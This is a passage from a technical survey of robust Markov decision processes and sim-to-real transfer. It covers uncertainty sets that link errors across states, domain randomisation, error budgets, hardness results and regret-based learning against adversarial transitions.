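A ball of uniform radius also works badly when the simulator is wrong in only one place. If the simulator has a wall where the real environment has a gate, the next state there is completely different, so the total variation radius would have to be 1 everywhere, and the ball would then contain every environment.

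### Variables missing from the simulator

So far we have assumed that the real environment is an MDP with the simulator's states but different transition probabilities. If those states omit something that affects the real transitions, the Markov assumption can fail, and then no transition kernel on those states describes the real process. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that most simulators carry out actions instantly, whereas real mechanical parts respond with a delay. This delay makes the next state depend on earlier commands as well. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) treats both the simulator and reality as partially observed processes, and its definition of the reality gap includes differences in what the agent observes.

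Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each successful push. A push succeeds with probability 0.9 if the motor is cold and 0.3 if it is hot. Pushing heats the motor, and one step of rest cools it. The simulator omits temperature and always uses 0.9. In reality, a push's chance of success depends on what the robot did one step earlier, so no single probability is correct.

The guarantee can still hold in this case. Nature may change the kernel at every step, so it is enough that the real transition probabilities, conditional on the full history, always stay in the ball. A total variation radius of 0.6 is large enough for this, and it guarantees constant pushing an average reward of at least 0.3 per step, which equals its actual long-run average.

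But the robot could earn 0.45 per step by alternating between pushing and resting, and the robust learner will not prefer this at any radius. In every kernel on the simulator's states, a rest earns nothing and does not improve the next push. The learner can discover the benefit only if its state includes the temperature or the previous action.

Adding past actions to the state also handles delays, but it makes the model much larger. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a delay of three steps, the enlarged model has a million states. The method also requires someone to suspect that there is a delay.

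### Accuracy that holds only in some places

Appel and Kosoy point out that realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. Suppose a simulator's total variation error is 0.001 on dry ground and 0.5 in mud. With a radius of 0.001, the floor is unreliable for any policy that may enter the mud. With a radius of 0.5, the planner looks only about two steps ahead, even on dry ground. No single radius suits both places, but an engineer who knew where the mud was could use a different radius for each.

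### A simulator too complex for the learner

Realizability is the assumption that one of the learner's models describes its environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy argue that this is unrealistic for the physical world, because an exact Markov description would need an astronomically large number of states and the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. They add that a simulation can also be too complex for the assumption to hold. The problem then begins in training, before deployment.

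For example, suppose braking in a detailed simulator succeeds with probability 0.95 on dry floor and 0.35 on ice, but the learner's models don't distinguish the two. If three quarters of its samples come from dry floor, its estimate settles at 0.8. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 around 0.8 covers probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9. This excludes both 0.95 and 0.35, so the ball doesn't even contain the simulator. The estimate also depends on the policy that collected the data, since a policy that crossed more ice would produce a lower estimate.

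Write P̃ for the description that the learner would settle on with unlimited simulator data. The earlier split into simulator error and sampling error then gains a middle term:

$$d(P,\hat P)\;\le\;d(P,P^\circ)+d(P^\circ,\tilde P)+d(\tilde P,\hat P)$$

More samples reduce only the last term, so the radius has to cover the other two. An engineer can check for the middle term by comparing the learner's predictions with fresh simulated data, but she needs real data to check for the first.

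Some learning theories allow for an inexact model class by adding an error term that grows with the distance between the class and reality. Appel and Kosoy object that these results typically need a good approximation over the whole state space, which brings back the problem of the mud. Their approach, discussed later, is to learn directly from the real environment with models that leave some behaviour unspecified.

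### Fitting a radius to each state

An engineer can use real trials to choose the radius at each state and action. In the simplest case, every action either succeeds or fails. By a standard concentration inequality, about 740 real trials of one action are enough to estimate its success probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. She can then set the radius to the observed difference from the simulator plus 0.05. For 95% confidence that the real kernel lies in the ball across 10,000 state-action pairs, she needs about 2,600 trials of each pair, or 26 million in all. But with that much data, she could centre the ball on the real frequencies and discard the simulator.

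She could run fewer trials by assuming, for example, that the simulator's error is the same throughout each of ten regions. About 1,200 trials per region would then be enough, or 12,000 in total, but the guarantee would depend on having drawn the regions correctly.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* replaces fixed regions with a learned function that predicts a radius from the current context. This 2026 paper concerns robust optimisation in general, not MDPs. It fits the radius to a high quantile of past prediction errors. For the 95% quantile, fitting penalises a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. A well-fitted radius therefore covers about 95% of errors in each context. This is weaker than the condition for the floor, which requires the kernel to stay in the ball at every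 step. If each step had an independent 5% chance of an error larger than the radius, a 20-step run would have a 64% chance of at least one such error.

### Sets built from real data

A Bayesian set combines the simulator with real trials. The earlier braking robot stops with probability 0.80 in the simulator and 0.75 on the real floor. An engineer who trusts the simulator as much as ten real trials starts with the equivalent of eight successes and two failures. After she observes 30 successes in 40 real trials, her estimate is 0.76, with a 95% posterior interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.87. A policy's worst case over such intervals for all state-action pairs is a lower bound on its real performance that holds with a known posterior probability, provided her initial beliefs were reasonable and the floor's friction doesn't change.

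If she had given the simulator as much weight as 1,000 trials, the same data would have produced an interval of about 0.77 to 0.82, which excludes the real value. The choice of weight is a judgement, like the choice of a ball's radius. Real data eventually outweigh the simulator, but with a weight of 1,000 that takes thousands of trials.

Estimating a few physical parameters often takes less data than estimating a whole kernel. One can then train the policy on simulators with parameters drawn from the plausible range. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports that Fickinger and colleagues (2026) proved that a method for fitting such ranges to recorded real data is statistically consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the right answer as the data grow without limit. Because this guarantee concerns only the limit, an engineer can't use it to work out how much data she needs.

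A policy can often infer the parameter value during a simulated run and then specialise to it. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) finds that such a policy is less robust if the real system's parameters later change, and proposes keeping uncertainty about the parameters steady throughout training.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, replace the ball with mixtures of several kernels, such as simulators of a warehouse with low, normal and peak demand. Nature can choose different mixing weights in each state. Their method needs samples only from the listed simulators, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε². The floor holds if the real kernel is one of these mixtures at every state, and establishing that again requires outside evidence.

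Simulators at either end of a parameter range may not cover the behaviour in between. If a robot slides exactly 1 metre at high friction and exactly 3 metres at low friction, no mixture of the two lets it stop at 2 metres, so the worst case over the mixtures does not account for a hole there.

### Moving the centre towards reality

Real trials can also correct the simulator, which brings the centre closer to reality and allows a smaller radius. Jiang's first algorithm corrects one state-action pair at a time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SimOpt, which uses runs on the real robot to adjust the distribution of the simulator's parameters. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) approximates the real environment by combining several inaccurate simulators, with weights that depend on the state. With three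 simulators and weights that sum to 1, the learner has to determine two numbers per state instead of a full next-state distribution for every action.

None of these corrections makes the radius zero. If no parameter setting reproduces the real machine, calibration finds the closest setting, but a gap remains between the simulator and the machine. The engineer has to estimate this gap from real trials that she did not use for calibration, and the floor then depends on her estimate.

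### Training on both kinds of data

The learner can instead pool real and simulated samples. In the earlier example, the braking probability was 0.80 in the simulator and 0.75 in reality. With 100 real trials alone, the typical error of the estimate is 0.043. Averaging that estimate equally with the simulator's exact value halves the random error but adds a bias of 0.025, which reduces the typical error overall to 0.033. With 10,000 real trials, the same averaging raises the typical error from 0.004 to 0.025. Simulated data should therefore get less weight as real data accumulate, and the best weight depends on the simulator's unknown error.

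The survey *Physical AI* describes a related practice in robotics, combining real demonstrations with simulated data from close replicas of the task and from more general environments. It gives no guarantee for this practice.

Wagenmaker and colleagues use the simulator to learn how to explore. Their algorithm trains a set of policies that together reach many situations in the simulator. It then runs these policies on the real system, adds random actions, and learns the task from the resulting data. They prove that the algorithm needs a number of real episodes polynomial in the horizon H and 1/ε, whereas transferring the simulator's best policy and adding random actions can take exponentially many.

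The theorem is of little practical use as it stands. It covers environments in which d features determine the transitions, and it requires a very accurate simulator. With ten features, ten steps and four actions, the total variation error must be below about 1 in 4 million everywhere. A standard bound, which Wagenmaker and colleagues also state, implies that the simulator's best policy would then lose at most 0.00005 out of a possible 10 in reality. The theorem requires about 10⁵² real episodes, before constants, to improve on that.

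The robot experiment is more encouraging. A robot arm had to push a puck. The policy transferred directly from the simulator failed in all six trials, while the new method, which kept learning from real data, succeeded in all six. This is a single task with few trials, but the mismatch between simulator and robot was real and large enough to make direct transfer fail.

The algorithm in the theorem ends by running both the newly learned policy and the simulator's best policy in reality and keeping the one that earns more reward. Such a test gives a lower bound on a policy's true average reward, even when the real environment lies outside the ball. If the total reward per trial lies between 0 and 1, then after 100 independent trials of a fixed policy, its true average is at least the observed average minus 0.12, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 trials, the margin is 0.012. These margins don't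 depend on the number of states, and they hold even if the simulator omitted a variable. But the bound applies only to the conditions tested, and *Physical AI* warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments.

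## When a simulator's errors are linked across states

If a simulator has the wrong friction coefficient, its transitions are wrong wherever the robot brakes, turns or pushes something, and all these errors come from a single number. A rectangular ball doesn't capture this link, because it allows the error at each state and action to vary independently. Suppose a robot has to slide a crate across a floor and then stop. A slippery floor makes the sliding easier and the stopping harder, and a sticky floor does the reverse. The ball also contains a floor that is sticky under the crate and slippery under the robot's wheels, which makes both harder, and the robust policy is optimised for that floor.

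The link between errors matters when a parameter value that hurts at one state helps at another, because the rectangular worst case is then too pessimistic. If the robot only has to brake ten times in a row, low friction is the most harmful value every time, so low friction across the whole floor can do as much harm as ten separate errors.

### Out and back in an unknown wind

A drone flies out to the left and then back to the right. It earns a reward of 1 for each leg it finishes on time, which requires a tailwind. The wind blows either left or right for the whole run, but nobody knows which. The drone could instead take a sheltered route that earns a reward of 0.8 in any wind.

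| Wind on the way out | Wind on the way back | Open route | Sheltered route |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | 0.8 |
| right | right | 1 | 0.8 |
| left | right | 2 | 0.8 |
| right | left | 0 | 0.8 |

Only the first two rows can happen, so the open route always earns 1. But because the two legs start from different states, a rectangular set that contains the first two rows must also contain the other two. The worst case for the open route is then a headwind in both directions, which earns 0. The robust learner therefore takes the sheltered route, and would do so even if that route earned only 0.01.

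The same thing happens with weaker winds. Suppose each leg is on time with probability 0.5 in the simulator's calm air, and the real wind raises this to 0.8 on one leg and lowers it to 0.2 on the other. The open route still earns 1 on average, but its worst case in a total variation ball of radius 0.3 is 0.4.

The rectangular floor is still valid because the ball contains both real winds, and it is exact if the wind can turn between the legs. Grand-Clément shows more generally that if nature can choose a new kernel from the set at every step, after seeing the current state, a linked set has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set containing it.

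Some refinements of the ball do not solve the problem. Hwang and Hong exclude kernels that move a drone across the map in one step, but their set is still rectangular, so a gust may push the drone left in one place and right in the next. Zhang and colleagues define their set by physical parameters, and their objective uses one parameter value for the whole run. But the Bellman update they derive from it chooses a new worst case at every state and action, so friction can still change from place to place.

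### Why linked sets are hard to solve

A program can find the worst case one state at a time when the uncertainty set is rectangular, but not when errors are linked across states, because the error at one state then limits the possible errors at others.

Grand-Clément's proof that finding the worst case can then be NP-hard, adapted from one by Goh and colleagues, uses a traveller moving between n cities. She has no choices to make, and she earns 1 whenever she is in her home city. Nature picks the probabilities of taking each road, under one linking constraint: the probabilities of the roads into each city must also add up to 1. This constraint guarantees that she gets home at least once every n steps on average, so her discounted reward can't fall below

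$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,n}}$$

For five cities and γ = 0.9, this is about 2.44. Nature can push the reward down to that figure only if the route always returns home after exactly n steps, which requires a round trip that visits every city once. Computing nature's worst case would therefore also determine whether a road map has such a round trip, which is an NP-hard problem.

The traveller's uncertainty set is convex, so convexity doesn't remove the difficulty. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also reports this. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general either.

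These results concern the hardest linked sets, and a single unknown friction coefficient is much easier to handle. An engineer can find the worst case of a fixed policy for friction between 0.30 and 0.60 by evaluating the policy at 0.30, 0.31 and so on, which takes 31 ordinary evaluations. With ten unknown parameters, a grid with 31 values for each has about 820 trillion points. Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one, and Grand-Clément cites hardness results even for a finite list of kernels.

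When errors are linked, a state may also have no single best action. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the same unknown p governs the transitions out of two states. If the run starts in the second state, the best policy always takes action 1 there. If a coin toss decides between the two starting states, the best policy takes action 1 in the second state only half the time. The worst p for the decision-maker differs between the two states, but both must share one p, and the decision-maker can exploit this by randomising. A Bellman equation can't produce a policy that depends on the starting state in this way, because it gives each state a value that doesn't depend on where the run began.

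*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also proves that dynamic programming works in full generality only for rectangular and s-rectangular uncertainty sets. Using dynamic programming with any other set requires extra assumptions about the rewards or about what the decision-maker can observe.

### Links within a state, and shared factors

An s-rectangular set links errors only within a state, so it cannot represent an unknown number that affects the transitions out of two different states. It can represent the slope of a single ramp if the robot visits the ramp in only one state of the model, but not floor friction or the drone's wind. With an s-rectangular set, the worst case for the drone's open route is therefore still 0. The problem stays tractable if the set is convex, but the user has to know which errors vary together at each state.

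An r-rectangular set does link errors across states. It treats every next-state distribution as a mixture of r shared distributions, called factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s')$$

The user knows the mixing weights u, and nature chooses each factor w_i independently from its own set. For example, a robot arm might drop a part on 2% of its slow moves and 10% of its fast ones. The distribution of where dropped parts land is unknown, but it is the same for slow and fast moves. That distribution is a shared factor, and its weights are 0.02 for slow moves and 0.10 for fast ones. Grand-Clément credits this model to a 2018 paper by Goh and colleagues.

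*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* lists r-rectangular sets among those that dynamic programming handles efficiently. Grand-Clément adds the condition that the reward must not depend on the next state. Under this condition, dropped parts do the most harm when they land in the places with the lowest value, and those places are the same for every move. A single choice of the factor is therefore the most harmful one everywhere, so the link doesn't limit the harm nature can do. Every policy that reacts only to the current state has the same worst case over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest rectangular set containing it. The model is tractable because the link has no effect on these policies' values. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* likewise concludes that such sets in general may describe the uncertainty better but don't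 change how policies are assessed.

If the reward does depend on the next state, the link matters, and even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément acknowledges ChatGPT's help in finding the proof. In a two-state example of Grand-Clément's with a single shared factor and γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past guarantees a return of −3.33, while a policy that adapts to the outcome of the first transition guarantees −2.66.

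R-rectangularity doesn't help with the drone in either case. The outbound and return legs lead to different next states, so they can't share a factor, and nature can still choose a headwind for each.

### A budget of errors

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that a rectangular set lets every parameter take its worst value at once, which rarely happens in practice. They instead let the environment depart from the simulator at most D times.

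The timing of nature's choices decides whether this is tractable. If nature must pick the D faulty states in advance, and the decision-maker can't see which they are, the problem is NP-hard even when nature's options at each state lie on a line between two points. (It is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.) If nature spends its budget during the run, and the decision-maker sees each departure after it happens, the problem becomes easy. The program keeps track of the remaining budget d along with the state, and works backwards from the last step:

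$$V_t(s,d)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)V_{t+1}(s',d),\;\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big\}\Big]$$

The first sum applies when the centre model is followed, which leaves the budget unchanged. The second applies when there is a departure from that model, which uses one unit of the budget and is possible only if d is at least 1. The table of values grows by a factor of D + 1.

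The budget can change which decision is best. The rover can drive to a far rock worth 1, ten moves away, or a near rock worth 0.6, three moves away. With a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the worst case is a 0.1 probability of being stranded at every move. The worst-case expected values are then 0.35 for the far rock and 0.44 for the near one, so the rover should choose the near rock. If the budget limits this risk to two moves, the values are 0.81 and 0.49, and the rover should choose the far rock.

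Mannor and colleagues also show how to choose D if departures are independent and their probability is known. For 100 steps with a 2% chance of a departure at each, their formula gives at most six departures with 95% confidence. They tested the method on a simulated shop that normally has about ten customers a day, with occasional rushes of 20. With D near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as the best policy based on the true odds of a rush. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse. The simulated rushes were independent, as the method assumes, so the experiment gives little evidence about errors with a common cause.

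A budget handles errors with a common cause badly. A wrong friction coefficient, for example, makes every braking action depart from the centre model, so D must be large enough to cover them all, which makes the set rectangular again. The drone example has the same problem, because a steady wind counts as two departures when calm air is the centre. A budget of one gives the open route a worst case of 0.5 but excludes both real winds, while a budget of two again allows a headwind in both directions. The approach suits a helicopter that may meet a storm, one of Mannor and colleagues' own examples, because storms are rare and the pilot can see them. Grand-Clément points out that this visibility is a strong assumption, since an agent normally sees only the next state and not the probabilities that produced it.

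### Keeping track of what is still possible

The same three researchers generalised the budget in 2016 to k-rectangular sets. During a run, the decision-maker sees the transition probabilities nature has chosen so far, which limit what nature can choose later. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, nature's choices at other states can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for that group. A rectangular set has k = 1, because choices at other states don't affect the possibilities. A budget of D departures has k = D + 1, because the possibilities depend only on how many departures are left, from 0 to D.

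The method adds the current set of possibilities to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k, and then applies the robust Bellman equation. In the drone example, the three sets are wind in either direction, left only and right only. If the wind blows right on the way out, it has to blow right on the way back, so the open route's worst case is 1 and the drone correctly takes that route.

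Friction is harder to handle. If the coefficient can be any number between 0.3 and 0.6, and the decision-maker sees the exact probabilities at one state, then each value of friction leaves a different set of possibilities at the other states, so no finite k is enough. Replacing the range with 20 candidate values makes k finite, but if an observation can rule out some candidates and leave others, there can be up to about a million different sets of remaining candidates. Grand-Clément lists large k as one limitation of the approach. Two others are that the decision-maker has to observe nature's choices directly, and that no state may occur twice in a run, which restricts the method to finite horizons.

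### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation keeps errors linked across states without solving a worst-case problem. Before each training episode, the program draws the uncertain parameters, such as friction or wind speed, from a range and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. It trains one policy to earn the highest average reward over these draws. If the wind is equally likely to blow either way, the drone's open route averages 1 and the sheltered route 0.8, so the drone learns to take the open route.

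Domain randomisation therefore drops both assumptions of the ball-based approach. The candidate environments are all those the simulator can produce by changing its parameters, whatever their distance from a centre, and the training data come from all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider the need for many simulated environments a drawback, and describe training on a single parameter setting as requiring fewer resources and being more practical. Domain randomisation also can't be used with a simulator that has no adjustable parameters.

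In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) ask how much such a policy can lose in reality. They treat the simulator as a set of MDPs and assume that the real environment is one of them. The loss is the best possible return in the real environment minus the policy's return there.

This loss is small only if the policy has memory. Suppose the wind stays the same for 100 legs, and the drone chooses a direction for each leg and earns 1 whenever it has a tailwind. A policy without memory earns 50 on average. A policy with memory can guess on the first leg and use the result to fly with the wind from then on, which earns 99.5 on average. It loses only 0.5 compared with knowing the wind from the start, however long the run.

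This also explains how maximising an average can protect the policy in one particular environment. A learning algorithm is itself a policy with a memory. Suppose some algorithm loses at most B in each of M simulated environments, compared with the best policy for that environment. The policy with the best average then has an average loss of at most B. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real environment, which is one of the M, satisfies

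$$\text{loss in reality}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{loss}_i\;\le\;M\,B$$

An algorithm that learns quickly in every environment thus gives a limit on the loss, even though nobody has to run it. Chen and colleagues build their proofs on a reduction of this kind. For runs of H steps, with at most 1 to earn per step, they obtain the following limits, leaving out constants and factors that don't depend on H:

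- With finitely many environments, each pair of which differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows like (log H)³.
- With finitely many environments that may be hard to tell apart, it grows like √H, up to logarithms. The same holds for a continuous range of parameters under a smoothness condition.

For H = 10,000, √H is 100, or 1% of the most the policy could earn. The first limit is larger at this length, since (log H)³ is about 780. If one ignores the constants and the extra logarithms, it becomes the smaller of the two only for runs longer than about 24 million steps.

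### What the average leaves out

The theorems require every mistake to be reversible. Chen and colleagues assume that in each environment the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, and they prove that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H. If the wrong door in the earlier example of two buildings locked behind the robot for the remaining 1,000 steps, memory wouldn't help, because the robot would discover its mistake too late to correct it. Machines that can break and drones that can fall into the sea also violate the assumption, and those are the accidents engineers most want a guarantee against.

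Maximising the average can also produce a policy that fails in a rare environment. Suppose that, across 100 simulated environments, one policy earns 0 in one environment and 1 in each of the others, while a second policy earns 0.98 in all of them. Domain randomisation selects the first, because its average is 0.99. A worst-case method over the same environments selects the second. The factor M in the inequality accounts for this, since the real loss can be M times the average loss. The result depends on both the range of the parameters and the distribution over them, and the user has to choose both.

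Chen and colleagues make two idealisations that favour the method. They assume that training finds the policy that does best on average, which is difficult because the agent never sees which environment it is in. Engineers normally use a neural network with memory and accept the policy that training produces. They also assume that some parameter setting reproduces reality exactly. A total variation ball allows for a small error of any kind, but a simulator with adjustable friction and mass can't produce a loose wheel, however widely those two parameters are varied. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes the usual hope that, with enough variability, the real world will look like one more variation. That hope is reasonable only for the features that the simulator varies.

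### The evidence from robots

Chen and colleagues cite two well-known successes. In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained vision-based controllers for a quadrotor entirely on synthetic images with highly randomised rendering. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects, randomising friction and other physical parameters as well as the objects' appearance. Policies trained this way have worked on physical machines without further training, which is stronger evidence than a test in an altered simulator, but neither success shows that optimising for an average is better than optimising for a worst case. The quadrotor result also bears less directly on linked errors in a transition kernel, because randomising the rendering changes what the camera sees but not the physics.

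*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* and *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, the two 2026 papers discussed earlier, caution that more simulation doesn't correct a wrong distribution of settings, and that a policy that specialises to the parameters it infers is less robust if they later change. For example, a drone that has learned to fly in wind from the left is badly prepared if the wind changes direction.

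In that situation it helps that a rectangular set treats errors as independent. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulated test in which a physical parameter wandered at random during each episode. Their agent, trained on one setting with a worst-case penalty, did better than agents trained with simpler penalties or none. The test didn't compare the method with domain randomisation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two.

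The engineer's choice depends largely on whether the unknown parameter stays constant and how much harm the first mistake would do. If the wind is steady and a late delivery does little harm, she has good reason to randomise the wind in the simulator and give the policy a memory. If the wind can change at any moment, or one headwind would put the drone in the sea, the ball's pessimism is easier to justify, and the sheltered route at 0.8 may be the right choice.

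## Learning from the real environment without a trusted simulator

A guarantee built on a simulator needs evidence for its radius, and for some environments nobody can build a simulator close enough to reality for a useful radius to exist. Appel and Kosoy study a learner that has no such simulator and acts in the real environment from the first episode. One of their examples is a robot that moves objects, cleans and cooks in a place with people. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements and the objects fairly well, but not the people, who may also behave differently tomorrow because of what the robot did today.

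The environment is still a robust MDP. When the learner takes action a in state s at step h, nature picks the distribution of the reward and next state from a set M(h, s, a). It can pick a different distribution at every visit, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner doesn't know the sets and observes only the resulting rewards and states, not nature's choices. The sets must be closed and convex, but they don't have to be balls, and there is no centre model to sample from. A set can have a single member where the environment is predictable and many where people are involved.

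### Maximin regret

When a learner explores a simulator, a crash during training costs nothing. Here every lost reward is a real loss, so the measure of success has to count it. Write V_M for the best robust value that any policy has when nature's options are the sets M, and R_t for the total reward in episode t. The maximin regret over T episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\text{environments consistent with }M}\Big(T\,V_M-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]\Big)$$

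An environment is consistent with M if nature always picks from the sets, whatever the history.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each delivery it makes on time, and it can take either a corridor or a lift. People in the corridor let it through with a probability that varies from day to day but never drops below 0.6. The lift arrives in time with probability at least 0.5. The corridor has the better guarantee, an expected reward of at least 0.6 per delivery, so the benchmark for 1,000 deliveries is 600. A robot that earns 570 falls 30 short of the benchmark. If people let the robot through more often than in the worst case and it earns 900, it beats the benchmark by 300.

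A learner usually has to meet several benchmarks of this kind at once, so the standard is stricter than it may look when the environment is favourable. If people in fact always let the robot through with probability at least 0.8, then "at least 0.6" and "at least 0.8" are both true descriptions of the corridor. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, which here is "at least 0.8". If the environment is an ordinary MDP and the class includes it, the learner must approach that MDP's optimal value.

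### Why not compare with the best policy in hindsight?

Research on adversarial environments more often compares the learner with the fixed policy that would have earned the most against nature's actual choices. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that trying to match this policy is hopeless when nature controls the transitions. Their construction works like a combination lock. At each of H steps, the learner sees one of two lights and presses one of two buttons. A secret rule, the same in every episode, determines the right button for each light, and the lock opens only if every press is right. Nature randomises the lights anew in each episode, so the learner cannot tell from the next light whether the last press was right.

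The only useful feedback is whether the lock opens at the end, and there are 2^H possible rules. A fixed policy that happens to follow the right rule opens the lock every time, but the learner has to find that rule by trial. Up to a constant, its regret in the worst case is at least

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^{H}\,T},\;T\big\}$$

With H = 30 there are about a billion rules, so after ten million episodes the learner has tried at most 1% of them. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the information isn't in the data. Maximin regret avoids the problem. If nature's options include keeping the lock shut, the guaranteed value is zero, and the learner has no regret if it fails to open the lock.

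A simpler example in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows how unreasonable the hindsight benchmark can be if it includes policies with memory. Nature tosses a fair coin at every step, and the learner earns 1 for correctly guessing the last toss of the episode. No learner can average more than ½. But if there are far fewer episodes than possible sequences of tosses, most sequences occur only once, and a policy chosen afterwards can use the earlier tosses to look up the last one. That policy averages at least ¾, even though it can't predict new tosses. The learner's regret after T episodes of H steps is therefore at least T/4 until T reaches 2^(H−2), which is about 270 million for H = 30.

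The exponential factor in the regret is smaller if transitions are adversarial at only a few steps. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) assumes that transitions are adversarial at Λ fixed steps of each episode and ordinary at the rest. Its regret bound against history-dependent policies grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but each extra adversarial step multiplies the bound by |S|√|A|, which is 20 with 10 states and 4 actions.

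### Telling ordinary transitions from adversarial ones

Work on learning in the robust MDP itself began in 2013 with a restricted case. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor give the learner an uncertainty set for every state-action pair. At some pairs an adversary can choose any transition probabilities in the set, while at the others the probabilities are fixed. The learner knows neither the fixed probabilities nor which pairs are adversarial. The paper compares its performance with that of the best robust policy that could be computed if both were known.

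Treating every pair as adversarial would be safe but too cautious. Treating every pair as ordinary can also fail, as an example from Lim and colleagues shows. In a version with numbers filled in, a courier can take a main road worth 0.5 a day, drive to a fork, or drive straight to a bridge. The fork leads either to a motorway worth 0.6 or to the bridge. The bridge leads to a road worth 0.6 or to one worth 0.25.

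For 1,000 days she takes the fork, which always leads to the motorway, and for another 1,000 she drives straight to the bridge, which always leads to the good road. She earns 0.6 every day. Nature then changes the transitions, so that the fork always leads to the bridge and the bridge to the bad road. She takes the fork for 1,000 more days. In her records, the bridge has now led to the good road half the time, so she values it at 0.425. The fork has led to the motorway half the time and to the bridge half the time, so she values it at about 0.51. She still prefers the fork to the main road, although it has earned her only 0.25 a day for the last 1,000 days. Her total is 1,450, and she would have earned 1,500 by taking the main road every day. The shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the phases.

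Her averages are correct, but they combine outcomes that never occurred together. The bridge was good only when she drove straight to it. An ordinary learning algorithm relies on the Markov property to combine outcomes this way, and an adversary that reacts to history violates that property.

The algorithm of Lim and colleagues, OLRM, adds a check to a standard method called UCRL2:

1. Treat every state-action pair as ordinary at first.
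2. Compute a policy, using observed frequencies plus an exploration bonus at ordinary pairs and the worst member of the known set at pairs marked adversarial.
3. Run the policy. At each visit to an ordinary pair, compare the predicted value of the next state with the value of the state that came up, and add the difference to a running total for that pair.
4. If the total becomes too large for chance to explain, mark the pair as adversarial and compute a new policy.

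With H steps per episode, n visits to the pair and τ steps in all, the limit on the total is

$$5H\sqrt{n\,|S|\,\log\frac{4|S||A|H\tau^2}{\delta}}$$

In the reviews of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer worried that because this limit grows without end, nature could behave well for a long time and then do unlimited damage undetected. Lim and colleagues replied that the limit grows only like √n, whereas a persistent shortfall grows like n and must eventually exceed it. Detection can still be slow. For 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million steps in all, no behaviour can fail the check until a pair has had about 9,500 visits. The check also does not flag odd behaviour that does no harm, since the learner need not guard against it.

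The regret of OLRM is at most of order

$$|S|\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

up to logarithms, which matches the bound for UCRL2 in an ordinary MDP. In the journal version, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016), in *Reinforcement learning in robust markov decision processes*, describe this protection as coming at "virtually no extra cost". That is fair as a comparison of bounds, but it takes the sets as given. Two reviewers objected to this, and one suggested that learning without known sets would be the natural problem. Lim and colleagues agreed that it was one of their ultimate goals.

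### Learning without known sets

Tian and colleagues don't require the learner to know the sets. They describe the problem as a game against an opponent whose actions the learner can't see. A robust MDP fits this description if the opponent acts by choosing a distribution for every action the learner might take. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) had used the same worst-case benchmark, but for a learner that sees the opponent's actions. Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural for their purposes to assume that the learner sees these actions, and it is hard to see how a robot could observe the probability distribution behind a single event.

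If nature's choices are hidden, no amount of data reveals the kernel, because the same state and action may follow different probabilities each time. The algorithm of Tian and colleagues, V-OL, therefore doesn't estimate it. For each step and state it stores an estimate of the value and a set of weights for choosing actions. After an action, it moves the value estimate towards the sum of the reward, the estimated value of the next state and an exploration bonus. It also lowers the weight of actions that have done badly there, using a rule designed for gambling machines whose payouts an adversary controls. Its regret is at most of order

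$$H^2\,|S|^{1/3}|A|^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

up to logarithms, once T exceeds H³|S||A|. The number of options open to nature doesn't appear in the bound, which matters here because a set of distributions usually has infinitely many members.

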